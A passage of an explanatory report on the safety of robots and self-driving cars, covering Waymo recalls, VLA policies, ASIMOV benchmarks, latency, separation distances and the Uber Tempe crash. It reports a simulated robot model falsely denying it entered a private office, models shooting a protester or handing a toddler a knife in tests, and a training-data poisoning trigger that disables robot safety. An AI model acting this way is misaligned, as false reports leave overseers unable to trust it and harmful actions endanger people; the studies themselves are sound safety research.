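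Others suspect a broader change in how the cars drive. Waymo's product director, Chris Ludwick, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Setting off to avoid blocking a bus would fit that aim, but Ludwick was talking about busy San Francisco streets, not school buses.

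Missy Cummings, a roboticist at George Mason University, suspects that Waymo is relying more on end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor readings directly into driving decisions. She said in The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) that the incidents looked typical of a change in architecture. Koopman makes a similar guess. Waymo's Thirumalai has since said that purely end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety bar at its scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). That rules out a complete switch to end-to-end learning, though Waymo may still have made a partial one.

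The incident on 12 January 2026 involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car with nobody inside approaching a bus that was picking up students in clear daylight. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

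If the worker had answered correctly, the car would probably have waited. But unless the car sends such questions routinely, the question suggests that the software had not clearly identified lights and stop arms that it should have been able to detect. Better perception might have made the worker's answer unnecessary. A rule that a car never passes a bus that might be loading children would also have made the car wait, whatever the worker said. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause for this or the other Austin incidents.

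### What the car-park data can and can't explain

No public source shows that a gap in the training data caused any of these incidents. The main reason to suspect a gap is that Waymo went to collect recordings of bus lights, which would make sense if its engineers thought the cars sometimes misread the lights. The engineers may equally have wanted the recordings to test the software.

The collection was also narrow. Seven buses in one car park can show a range of lights and stop arms from many angles, but the bus on 12 January was on a five-lane road with other drivers passing it. If new places help more than extra recordings from the same place, as Lin and colleagues found with robot arms, recording for four hours in a car park would help less than recording for an hour in each of a few dozen streets.

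Waymo's record after the collection doesn't show whether the new data worked. Hafezizadeh was disappointed that the company's cars committed "another two or three violations", but Waymo may not have trained on the data by then. In January it was still "reviewing these learnings", and in February its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told senators that it was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns. Citations later dropped, but Waymo was making other changes to the software at the same time.

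### Closed lanes and hand signals

In 2026 Waymo's cars made another mistake that returned after a fix. In April, six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. More recordings of construction zones could help a car recognise them, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from giving too much priority to other dangers.

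Waymo changed both, and also made the cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. It finished updating all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June. Its cars entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the company is still working on a permanent remedy.

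A second recall, filed at the same time, covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The cars failed to stay stopped when officers signalled them to, and Waymo had installed a fix before it filed. This resembles the school-bus fault, in which a car stopped correctly and then set off too soon, but the published accounts don't establish a common cause. An earlier recall, over flooded roads, more clearly involved a fault in the cars' decisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed, but did not stop.

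Koopman thinks Waymo should have removed driving near school buses from the operating domain until the cars could handle it, as it did with freeways. Such a restriction protects people even when nobody knows whether the fault lies in the data, a rule or the remote staff. Koopman notes that school districts publish their stops and times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. But the restriction would have cut service substantially. The district asked for restrictions totalling just over eight hours every school day, although Cummings thought 45 minutes each morning and afternoon would be enough.

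### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Much of the necessary evidence is in Waymo's logs. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and which software version it was running at each incident. It also requested video starting at least 30 seconds before each violation, along with the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. If a log shows that the car labelled the stop arm correctly and then planned a path past it, misreading the signals did not cause the violation. None of the letter's 12 requests is specifically about training data.

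To find out whether data was the problem, Waymo could replay each incident in simulation and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change in the replay | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of bus recording | Train two versions that differ only in whether they include the new recordings | Only the version with the new recordings stays stopped |
| Viewing angle | Turn the bus so that its lights and stop arm face the car | The car now stays stopped |
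| Rule against blocking priority vehicles | Switch off the rule | The car now stays stopped |
| More assertive driving | Restore the earlier, more cautious settings | The car now stays stopped |
| Remote worker's mistake | Change the answer from "No" to "Yes" | The car now stays stopped |

An incident may have more than one fix. On 12 January, for example, either clearer perception or a correct answer might have been enough, and Waymo could reasonably improve both.

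Waymo would have to keep the replayed incidents out of the training data, or the test would partly measure memorisation. The simulator would also have to generate part of each scene, because the recorded traffic was reacting to a car that kept driving. Finally, a car that stopped and never set off again would pass every replay in the table, so Waymo would need to run both versions through thousands of ordinary encounters with buses, including the moment when the lights go off and the stop arm folds in.

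## Can knowledge from text and web images fill the gaps?

A large language model can state the law on passing a stopped school bus without having trained on any driving logs. It can also explain that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas. Many roboticists hope such knowledge can make up for missing robot data, since developers shouldn't stage such accidents and can't list every hazard in advance. Sinha and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen and assumes it won't mix bleach with ammonia. If developers built the robot's policy on a model trained on web text and images, the policy's parameters may already contain that knowledge, but it can prevent an accident only if it affects how the robot handles the bottles.

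### From web text to a moving arm

Web knowledge reaches a robot by two main routes. Developers can build it into the policy itself by turning a vision-language model into a VLA. They can also use a vision-language model as a planner, which uses camera images to select the next step, while a separate program computes the movements. Many humanoids use both routes. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement as three layers: a planner, a VLA that turns the plan into commands, and a controller that coordinates the motors.

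Knowledge can get lost on either route. If every demonstration of handing over an object, whether a spoon, a ball or a knife, shows an adult receiving it, the policy can learn to ignore who the recipient is. The original model could tell a toddler from an adult and explain why toddlers shouldn't have knives, but the training on robot data didn't require the policy to use either ability.

If the robot uses a planner, the loss can occur when the planner passes its decision to the VLA. For example, the instruction "Bring the knife" leaves out that the handle should point towards the person. The VLA may also do something other than what the planner decided. Sinha and colleagues call this reasoning-action misalignment. The term also covers cases where the robot does the right thing for the wrong reason, which are harder to notice.

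Huh and colleagues remove one of these handovers. In HomeBody, the planner directly calls ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer, and gets a report on how each one went. With GPT Astra as the planner, a Unitree G1 humanoid tidied a kitchen it had never been in, without any training data from that kitchen. However, the planner can only use the options that the skills offer. If the picking skill has no setting for which end of a knife to hold, the planner can't change the grip, even if it knows which end is safer.

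A rough calculation shows why a robot needs more than knowledge to act safely. To clean a floor, it might have to read two labels, recall that the contents react, plan how to keep them apart and carry out the plan. A written quiz about chemicals tests only the second step. If the robot manages these steps 95, 99, 97 and 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all four 82 per cent of the time. Perfect knowledge of chemistry would raise that to only 83 per cent, while improving the last step from 90 to 99 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent.

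Some of the knowledge a robot needs isn't on the web. It can learn from web pages that hot tea scalds and that peanuts can kill people who are allergic to them, but not how sharply its own arm can turn before a full mug spills or whether the child in the kitchen has a peanut allergy. The household has to supply such facts, and the robot has to remember them.

Web data can also introduce dangers. Sinha and colleagues describe how someone could poison a language model's training text so that a harmless-looking phrase, such as "for testing only", switches off the safety behaviour of any robot built on the model. Roboticists often can't check for this because they don't have full access to the training data of the models they use.

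### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has published a series of benchmarks, called ASIMOV, to test whether models understand semantic hazards. The first appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and included questions based on hospital injury reports. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored about 90 per cent on those questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6 per cent on the whole benchmark. The researchers also gave the models a "constitution", a set of written rules to check actions against. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92 per cent on the injury questions when its constitution was Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.7 per cent with a different constitution. Models that are now old scored this well, so a lack of general knowledge was probably not the main obstacle even in early 2025.

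Google DeepMind released a broader version, ASIMOV-2.0, with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It draws on NEISS, an American database of injuries treated in hospital emergency departments, and has three parts:

| Part | What the model receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Written scenarios | How dangerous the situation is and what an action would lead to |
| Video | Video clips made by Veo, Google's video generator | Whether a danger is developing |
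| Constraints | Tasks with limits for a particular robot body, such as force or reach | How to do the task within those limits |

Injury records are a sensible starting point because they show how people get hurt at home, rather than how an engineer imagines they might. But almost all of these injuries happened in homes without a robot, so the records are a poor guide to dangers that robots create. They also usually include no footage of the moments before the accident. Google DeepMind filled that gap with generated video, which may get the physics wrong or make a hazard easier to spot than it would be on a cluttered counter.

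*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, summarises the results of ASIMOV-2.0 as three gaps. Models understood danger better when reading text than when watching video or choosing actions. None of them reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Models small enough to run on a robot scored lower than the large models in data centres, though the large models take longer to respond. One would expect the first two gaps if models learn facts about danger from the web but little about recognising it through a robot's cameras or avoiding it with a robot's arm.

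Two more tests followed in 2026. Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. *ARC* describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because a model can pass it without anyone having decided what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November with Gemini Robotics 2.5. It tests whether a robot resists instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine task. On the same day, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 82 per cent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company didn't say the 99.5 per cent was a score on the new benchmark. If both figures come from the same test, the failure rate fell 36-fold, a large improvement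 in resisting deliberate misuse. But many household accidents don't involve deliberate misuse. For example, a parent might ask for a knife while a toddler is holding out her hand.

### The same situation in words and in simulation

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) compared what models say with what they do. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested the five latest Claude models on general release in six everyday scenarios. They presented each scenario both as a written hypothetical and while the model was controlling a simulated robot. Claude is a general-purpose model that takes in text and images, and Anthropic did not build it specifically for robots, so it is a good test of how far broad knowledge alone can take a robot.

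In the written versions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless, but they behaved much worse as robots. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had gone in.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, and they warn that the results don't reflect how often robots would fail in these ways in real homes and offices. Even within the simulated scene, 100 runs leave some uncertainty. If the runs were independent, Haiku's rate of bringing the knife is probably between 22 and 40 per cent.

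The models did much worse as simulated robots than on written versions of the same situations, and a lack of general knowledge can't easily explain the difference. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot. Some of the difference may come from the simulator, since a model trained mostly on photographs could misread computer-generated scenes. Real kitchens have their own difficulties, such as glare, clutter and objects hidden by the robot's own gripper.

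RoboHarm, a September 2026 benchmark, provides similar evidence from real robot arms. It recorded only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of hazardous instructions, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). One of its five tasks was the bleach example, in which the model was told to pour two containers into the same cup and only the labels showed that one was bleach and the other ammonia. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of the 20 requests to pour the chemicals. The word "stab" was in the instruction, but the model had to identify the chemical danger from the camera image. Another model, a VLA called MolmoAct2, could not refuse in words. A model that can only output movements needs to have learned a movement that serves as a refusal, such as putting the container down.

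### Perception, judgement and honesty

A robot might bring a toddler a knife because it mistook the knife for a spoon or didn't notice that the person was a toddler. Better recognition would fix these failures of perception. If the robot identified both correctly and brought the knife anyway, that would be a failure of judgement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues present the knife as an example of models failing to understand their environment, so perception is probably a large part of the problem. Testing a model on a written scenario wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the text already states the important facts.

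The private office is different because Fable 5.1 at least suspected the truth when it denied going in, so the denial wasn't an honest mistake. Going in may have been one, such as misreading a sign or losing track of which door was which. Better cameras could reduce the number of wrong rooms the robot enters but wouldn't make its account of them any more truthful. False reports are themselves dangerous. If a robot leaves hot tea within a child's reach and tells the parents it put the mug in the sink, they have no reason to check.

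*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) provides a clearer case of poor judgement. Models controlled a simulated delivery robot that had several tools, including a gun, and were told only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. It had apparently seen what was in its way. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. People might disagree about whether that was wrong, but few would defend shooting the protester.

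Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. All five models learned from large amounts of web text, so that text alone doesn't determine how a model behaves when it controls a robot. The later training that shapes a model's judgement probably matters too. No shootings in 30 runs of a scene is limited evidence, because by the rule of three the true rate in that scene could be as high as 10 per cent.

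To tell these failures apart, researchers could run the same scene several times and change how much help the model gets:

| Change to the test | Result | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct written list of the objects and people in view | The robot stops bringing the knife | Perception |
| Add the same list | The robot still brings the knife | Judgement, or movement |
| Compare the plan with the movement | The plan is to put the knife away, but the arm hands it over | Movement |
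| Compare the robot's report with its log and earlier reasoning | The report denies something that the reasoning acknowledged | Honesty |

Varying how a model controls the robot would also help identify movement failures. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to control robots, from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. If a model behaves safely when it can call a "put down" skill but not when it must command the motors directly, the problem is probably in turning decisions into movements, not in its judgement.

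### Recordings that connect knowledge to a scene

If the main problem is that models don't apply what they have learned to the scene in front of them, developers need recordings in which facts about knives or bleach change what the robot should do. They don't need to teach it every such fact again. The most useful recordings would probably come in pairs that differ in one detail that matters for safety. In one, an adult chopping onions asks for a knife and the robot brings it, handle first. In the other, the kitchen, knife and request are the same, but a toddler is reaching for the knife, so the robot's operator steers the arm away and sets the knife down at the back of the counter.

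Without the toddler recording, the policy can ignore who is there, and without the adult recording it can learn to avoid all knives, which would make it useless for cooking. The same approach works for bleach, with a second bottle that contains water in one recording and is labelled "ammonia" in the other. Developers should film from the robot's own cameras, with labels partly turned away and objects half hidden, because that is how the robot will see them. The recordings should also include the operator's spoken reason for stopping, so the model learns to connect the scene, the reason and the movement.

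Such recordings would be fairly cheap to make. Staging 50 hazards from injury records in 20 kitchens, with a dangerous and a safe version of each, would take 2,000 recordings, or about 11 hours of data at 20 seconds each. Operators could use a blunt knife, a doll and coloured water to avoid putting anyone in danger.

Fifty hazards are a tiny fraction of those in an ordinary home. The plan depends on the robot learning from them a general habit of checking a scene against what the original model learned from the web. If it learns only 50 separate rules, the approach is no better than listing hazards one by one.

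To find out which it has learned, a team could hold out another 20 hazards, as in the test proposed for rare events, and test each one both as text and on a robot. The gap would have closed if the robot caused harm about as rarely as the written answers did, including on those 20. The robot would also have to keep bringing knives to adults, since otherwise it could pass by refusing every request. If the models choose the harmful option in less than 1 per cent of written cases, showing that the robot matches that rate would take about 300 trials without harm for each hazard, or 6,000 in total. Most of these could run in a simulator, with a smaller number then run on a real arm.

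The team would need a different test for honesty, because a robot that makes no mistakes has none to hide. They could swap the signs on two doors so that the robot enters a private office by accident and finds out only once it is inside. They could then ask it where it has been.

To test whether the safe behaviour came from the web, the team could also train two policies on the same robot recordings, one starting from a vision-language model and the other from scratch. If only the first handles the 20 hazards missing from the recordings, the robot is using knowledge from the web. If both do equally badly, developers will have to record those hazards too.

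## How quickly must a robot see and react?

A robot that recognises a toddler and knows why she shouldn't have hot tea still has to stop before her hand reaches the mug. Whether it can depends on the distance, both their speeds and the robot's brakes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that engineers following the standard ISO 13855 assume a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a reaching hand moves at 2 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, a hand 50 centimetres from the mug reaches it in a quarter of a second. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes half a second to stop, even if it reacts instantly. The arm therefore has to move more slowly or keep further away, because a faster computer wouldn't shorten the braking time.

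### Where the time goes

Latency is the time from an event in the world to the robot's physical response. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the components of this delay on a real robot controlled by π0.5. The robot swung its joints back and forth while its camera filmed a marker on the arm and a screen showing the time. The researchers then compared the film with the computer's logs.

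| Part | Average delay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 17.7 ms | From capturing the scene to stamping the image with a time |
| Image transfer | 32.8 ms | From the timestamp to the image's arrival at the computer |
| Model | 61.6 ms | Computing the next action chunk |
| Motor response | 15.3 ms | From sending a command to the matching movement |
| Joint feedback | 26.4 ms | From the arm's true position to the computer's reading of it |

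The first four delays occur in sequence and add up to about 127 milliseconds, during which a walking person covers 20 centimetres. Joint feedback takes a separate path, so it doesn't add to that total. The total also leaves out the time spent preparing the image, sending data to and from the model, and waiting in queues.

The model accounts for less than half of the delay between image and movement. It normally builds each action chunk by refining random noise in ten steps. Wu and colleagues reduced this to two steps, which cut the model's time by 64 per cent, to 22 milliseconds. But the total delay fell by only 31 per cent, because the camera and motors were as slow as before.

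Images and joint readings take separate paths to the computer, so they also arrive with different delays. An image is about 50 milliseconds old on arrival, and a joint reading is about 26 milliseconds old. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 2.4 centimetres in that 24-millisecond difference, so a program that treats the image and the reading as simultaneous misjudges the gap between gripper and hand.

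Reaction time also depends on when an event happens. If the model starts each computation as soon as it finishes the last, an event just after it takes an image adds about 62 milliseconds to the delay, for a total of roughly 190 milliseconds. A robot that carries out a whole one-second action chunk before using a new image can react more than a second late.

### Why the slowest response matters

Average latency is a poor measure of safety. If 99 responses out of 100 take 0.1 seconds and the other takes 0.6, the average is 0.105 seconds. If a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, a safety margin based on that average would be 1.3 metres too short for the slow response. At ten responses a second, a slow one would occur about every ten seconds.

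Yang and colleagues point out that a 99th-percentile latency below the deadline doesn't guarantee that the model will always meet it. If safety depends on meeting a deadline, the developer has to establish an upper limit on the delay or show that a separate fallback will act in time when the model is late. Published averages can also leave out the worst cases. For instance, the 61.6-millisecond figure above excludes the first computation after start-up, when software compiles the model. Excluding it is reasonable for comparing models, but a robot mustn't move near anyone during that computation.

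Delays can also grow after release. In an example by Yang and colleagues, a robot has a deadline of 100 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile latency of 60 milliseconds when it goes on sale. When checked later, its latency has risen to 88 milliseconds. This is still within the deadline, but the margin has fallen from 40 milliseconds to 12.

### How much distance a robot needs

Engineers convert these delays into a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which a moving robot can still stop before it reaches an approaching person. With constant speeds and steady braking, it is

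S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, a is its braking deceleration, and T_s = v_r/a is its braking time. C allows for a body part that reaches past the point where the sensors detect it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. Yang and colleagues work through a case in which a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves at 1.0 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

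| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Robot's travel while it brakes | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 |
| Intrusion margin and position uncertainties | Assumed | 0.33 |
| Total | | 1.90 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement, so it depends heavily on how fast the engineer expects people to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move at 0.8 metres per second around a small arm that moves at 0.3 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a braking time of 0.15 seconds, the distance is about 0.35 metres. If people moved at normal walking speed, it would be about 0.53 metres.

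The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that robotics papers still cite. ISO (2025) published the current standard, the second edition of ISO 10218-2, in February 2025. It incorporates most of the specification's requirements. Its Annex L, on the separation distance, is normative, so a company that claims to meet the standard has to follow it. The standard applies to industrial workplaces and excludes consumer products and places open to the public. A household arm is therefore outside its scope, although the same physics applies.

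A factory can enforce the distance with a laser scanner. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with a protective field around the robot and a warning field around that. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when they enter the protective one. A safety filter can do something similar by predicting how small the gap will get while the robot stops, as in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

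Engineers can also turn the formula round. If a room allows only 1.5 metres of separation, the other values above determine how fast the robot may move:

| Reaction time | Fastest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.72 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.27 m/s |
| 0.7 s | 0.03 m/s |

Above about 0.73 seconds, no speed is slow enough, because the person covers the available distance before the robot has reacted at all.

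The required distance also changes as the robot ages. Yang and colleagues consider what happens if the reaction time rises by 60 milliseconds, worn brakes slow the robot at only 1.2 metres per second squared, and dirty sensors add 10 centimetres of uncertainty. The distance grows from 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and the brakes account for 0.70 metres of the 0.96-metre increase. A person 2 metres away would be safe by the original calculation but is now 86 centimetres too close.

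A walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest stopping time measured, and calls the resulting distance bounded rather than certified.

### The price of a slower detector

The formula expresses both detection accuracy and processing time as distances. Each extra 0.1 seconds of processing adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.1 = 0.26 metres to the required distance. A slower detector shortens that distance only if it reduces the position uncertainty by more than its extra processing time adds.

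Suppose one detector takes 50 milliseconds and locates people to within 15 centimetres, and another takes 150 milliseconds and locates them to within 5. The second reduces the uncertainty by 10 centimetres, but the robot and the person can move 26 centimetres closer together in the extra 100 milliseconds, so the robot needs 16 centimetres more room. Even a detector with no position error would lose its advantage over the first if it were more than about 58 milliseconds slower. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second only reduces the movement in those 100 milliseconds to 18.5 centimetres, because the person keeps walking.

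The faster detector will therefore usually be better when judged on position alone. But the formula assumes the robot has detected the person, so missed detections need to be counted separately.

If someone comes through a door 3 metres from the robot and the gap closes at 2.6 metres per second, it shrinks to 1.90 metres in 0.42 seconds. In that time, a fast detector that checks 20 images a second gets eight chances to notice the person, and a slow one that checks five a second gets two. If the fast detector misses a person in 20 per cent of images and the misses are independent, it misses all eight times in about one approach in 390,000. Under the same assumption, a slow detector that misses a person in 5 per cent of images misses both times in one approach in 400.

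The comparison reverses if the misses have a lasting cause, such as a dark coat against a dark door. The fast detector may then fail on every image in up to 20 per cent of approaches, and the slow one in only 5 per cent. An error rate per image can't show whether the misses have a lasting cause, so developers have to count misses per approach, with different people, clothes and lighting.

### Scoring a detector against the present

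Most tests of detectors compare the detector's answer with the image it analysed, ignoring how long the analysis took. Streaming accuracy, a measure introduced in 2020, compares the answer with the world as it is when the answer arrives.

Even a walking person can move far enough during processing to make an accurate detection out of date. Detectors mark a person with a box, and a common test divides the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover. A detection often counts as correct if this score is at least 0.5. Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around a person 50 centimetres wide who is walking across the camera's view at 1.6 metres per second. 0.1 seconds after the image was taken, the person has moved 16 centimetres and the score is 0.52, just enough to pass. After 0.2 seconds, the score is 0.22 and the detection counts as a miss.

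A detector can recover some of this loss by predicting the person's movement. If it estimates the person's speed and moves the box forward by 32 centimetres, the slower answer passes again, provided the person hasn't turned or stopped.

*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the idea to programs that locate objects in three dimensions from a car's cameras. If processing takes time τ, the result from an image taken at time t arrives at t + τ and is used until the next one arrives, at about t + 2τ, so the program must predict positions for that whole interval. If τ is 0.1 seconds, the information is always between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds old, and a pedestrian walks 16 to 32 centimetres in that time. Testers can set the delays to match their own hardware, since a detector that works well on a fast computer may work badly on the car's.

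Streaming accuracy is a fairer way to choose between detectors than ordinary accuracy. But it is still an average, so a detector can score well by correctly locating hundreds of parked cars even if it misses a child in front of the car.

### Four ways to trade accuracy for speed

Developers can usually reduce computation by shrinking the images. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, but it makes small or distant objects harder to detect. If a camera has a 70-degree field of view and produces images 1,280 pixels wide, a child's hand 8 centimetres across is about 24 pixels wide at 3 metres, and only 12 once the image is shrunk.

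Shrinking camera images makes a robot respond much faster only if processing them takes up much of the response time. In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid sent camera images and questions to a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters. Writing the answer took more than 85 per cent of the total time, so shrinking the images could have saved less than 15 per cent.

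A smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, saved much more time. It answered more than twice as fast as the larger model did in the cloud, but it was less accurate, scoring 28 per cent against 41 per cent on a public set of questions about robot tasks. On questions that the researchers collected with the humanoid, it did nearly as well at detecting people and following instructions, but worse at spatial relations and at moving appropriately among people. Newer models will score better, but these results suggest a sensible way to divide the work. A small, fast model can check whether somebody is there, while a larger one can assess, ideally before the arm picks up the mug, whether that person should have hot tea.

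Reaction time also depends on where the model runs. A robot can carry its own computer, send data to a distant data centre (the cloud), or use a nearby "edge" server, for instance one built into the mobile network. For the larger model, Ahmad and colleagues measured 1,685 milliseconds through the cloud and 1,600 from an edge server. Saving 85 milliseconds shortens the distance required by the separation formula by 22 centimetres, but the remaining 1.6 seconds would still add more than 4 metres. Neither arrangement is fast enough to stop an arm near a person. A connection can also drop out, so the program that triggers the stop should run on the robot.

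The fourth way is tracking. A tracker links detections of the same person from one image to the next and estimates where they are heading, which lets the robot act between detections. If someone walking at 1.6 metres per second speeds up by 3 metres per second squared, a prediction 0.2 seconds ahead that assumes constant speed is wrong by 6 centimetres. Without a prediction, the error would be 38 centimetres. But the tracker must correctly match detections to people.

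### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its tracking had failed in this way. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with an operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software calculated:

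| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
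| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as an object with no history of movement. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

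The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. It had 5.6 seconds and needed 2.1 at full braking, but the software took 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency.

The software then held back its braking for another second. Uber had designed it to do this in an emergency, to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle ran into the test car from behind, though the report doesn't link these to false alarms. But at 44 miles an hour, a car travels about 20 metres in a second.

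When the second was over, the software still didn't brake hard, because its design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough by itself. The software also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Based on the recorded speeds, braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only to about 35 miles an hour. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second squared each second, it would have slowed to about 23 miles an hour.

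The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor management of safety. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated its braking system on 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

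Uber's software discarded an object's history when its classification changed, and more driving data would not have fixed that rule. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history, allow for such crossings, and remove the one-second wait. In a simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

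A robot arm can often tolerate false alarms better than a car can, because nobody is driving behind it. It can stop at the first sign of a person and check afterwards, provided it brakes gently enough not to spill what it is carrying. A two-second stop for a false alarm every ten minutes would take up about 0.3 per cent of its working time. Checking for a second before stopping would add 2.6 metres to the distance it has to keep from people.

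## Do faster or more accurate models act more safely?

A protective stop halts the robot when somebody gets too close. The rest of the time, the policy controls how the arm moves, using an image that is already out of date. A larger model usually interprets a scene more accurately but takes longer to run, so each movement is based on an older image. Observation staleness is the age of that image when the robot moves.

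### Moving targets

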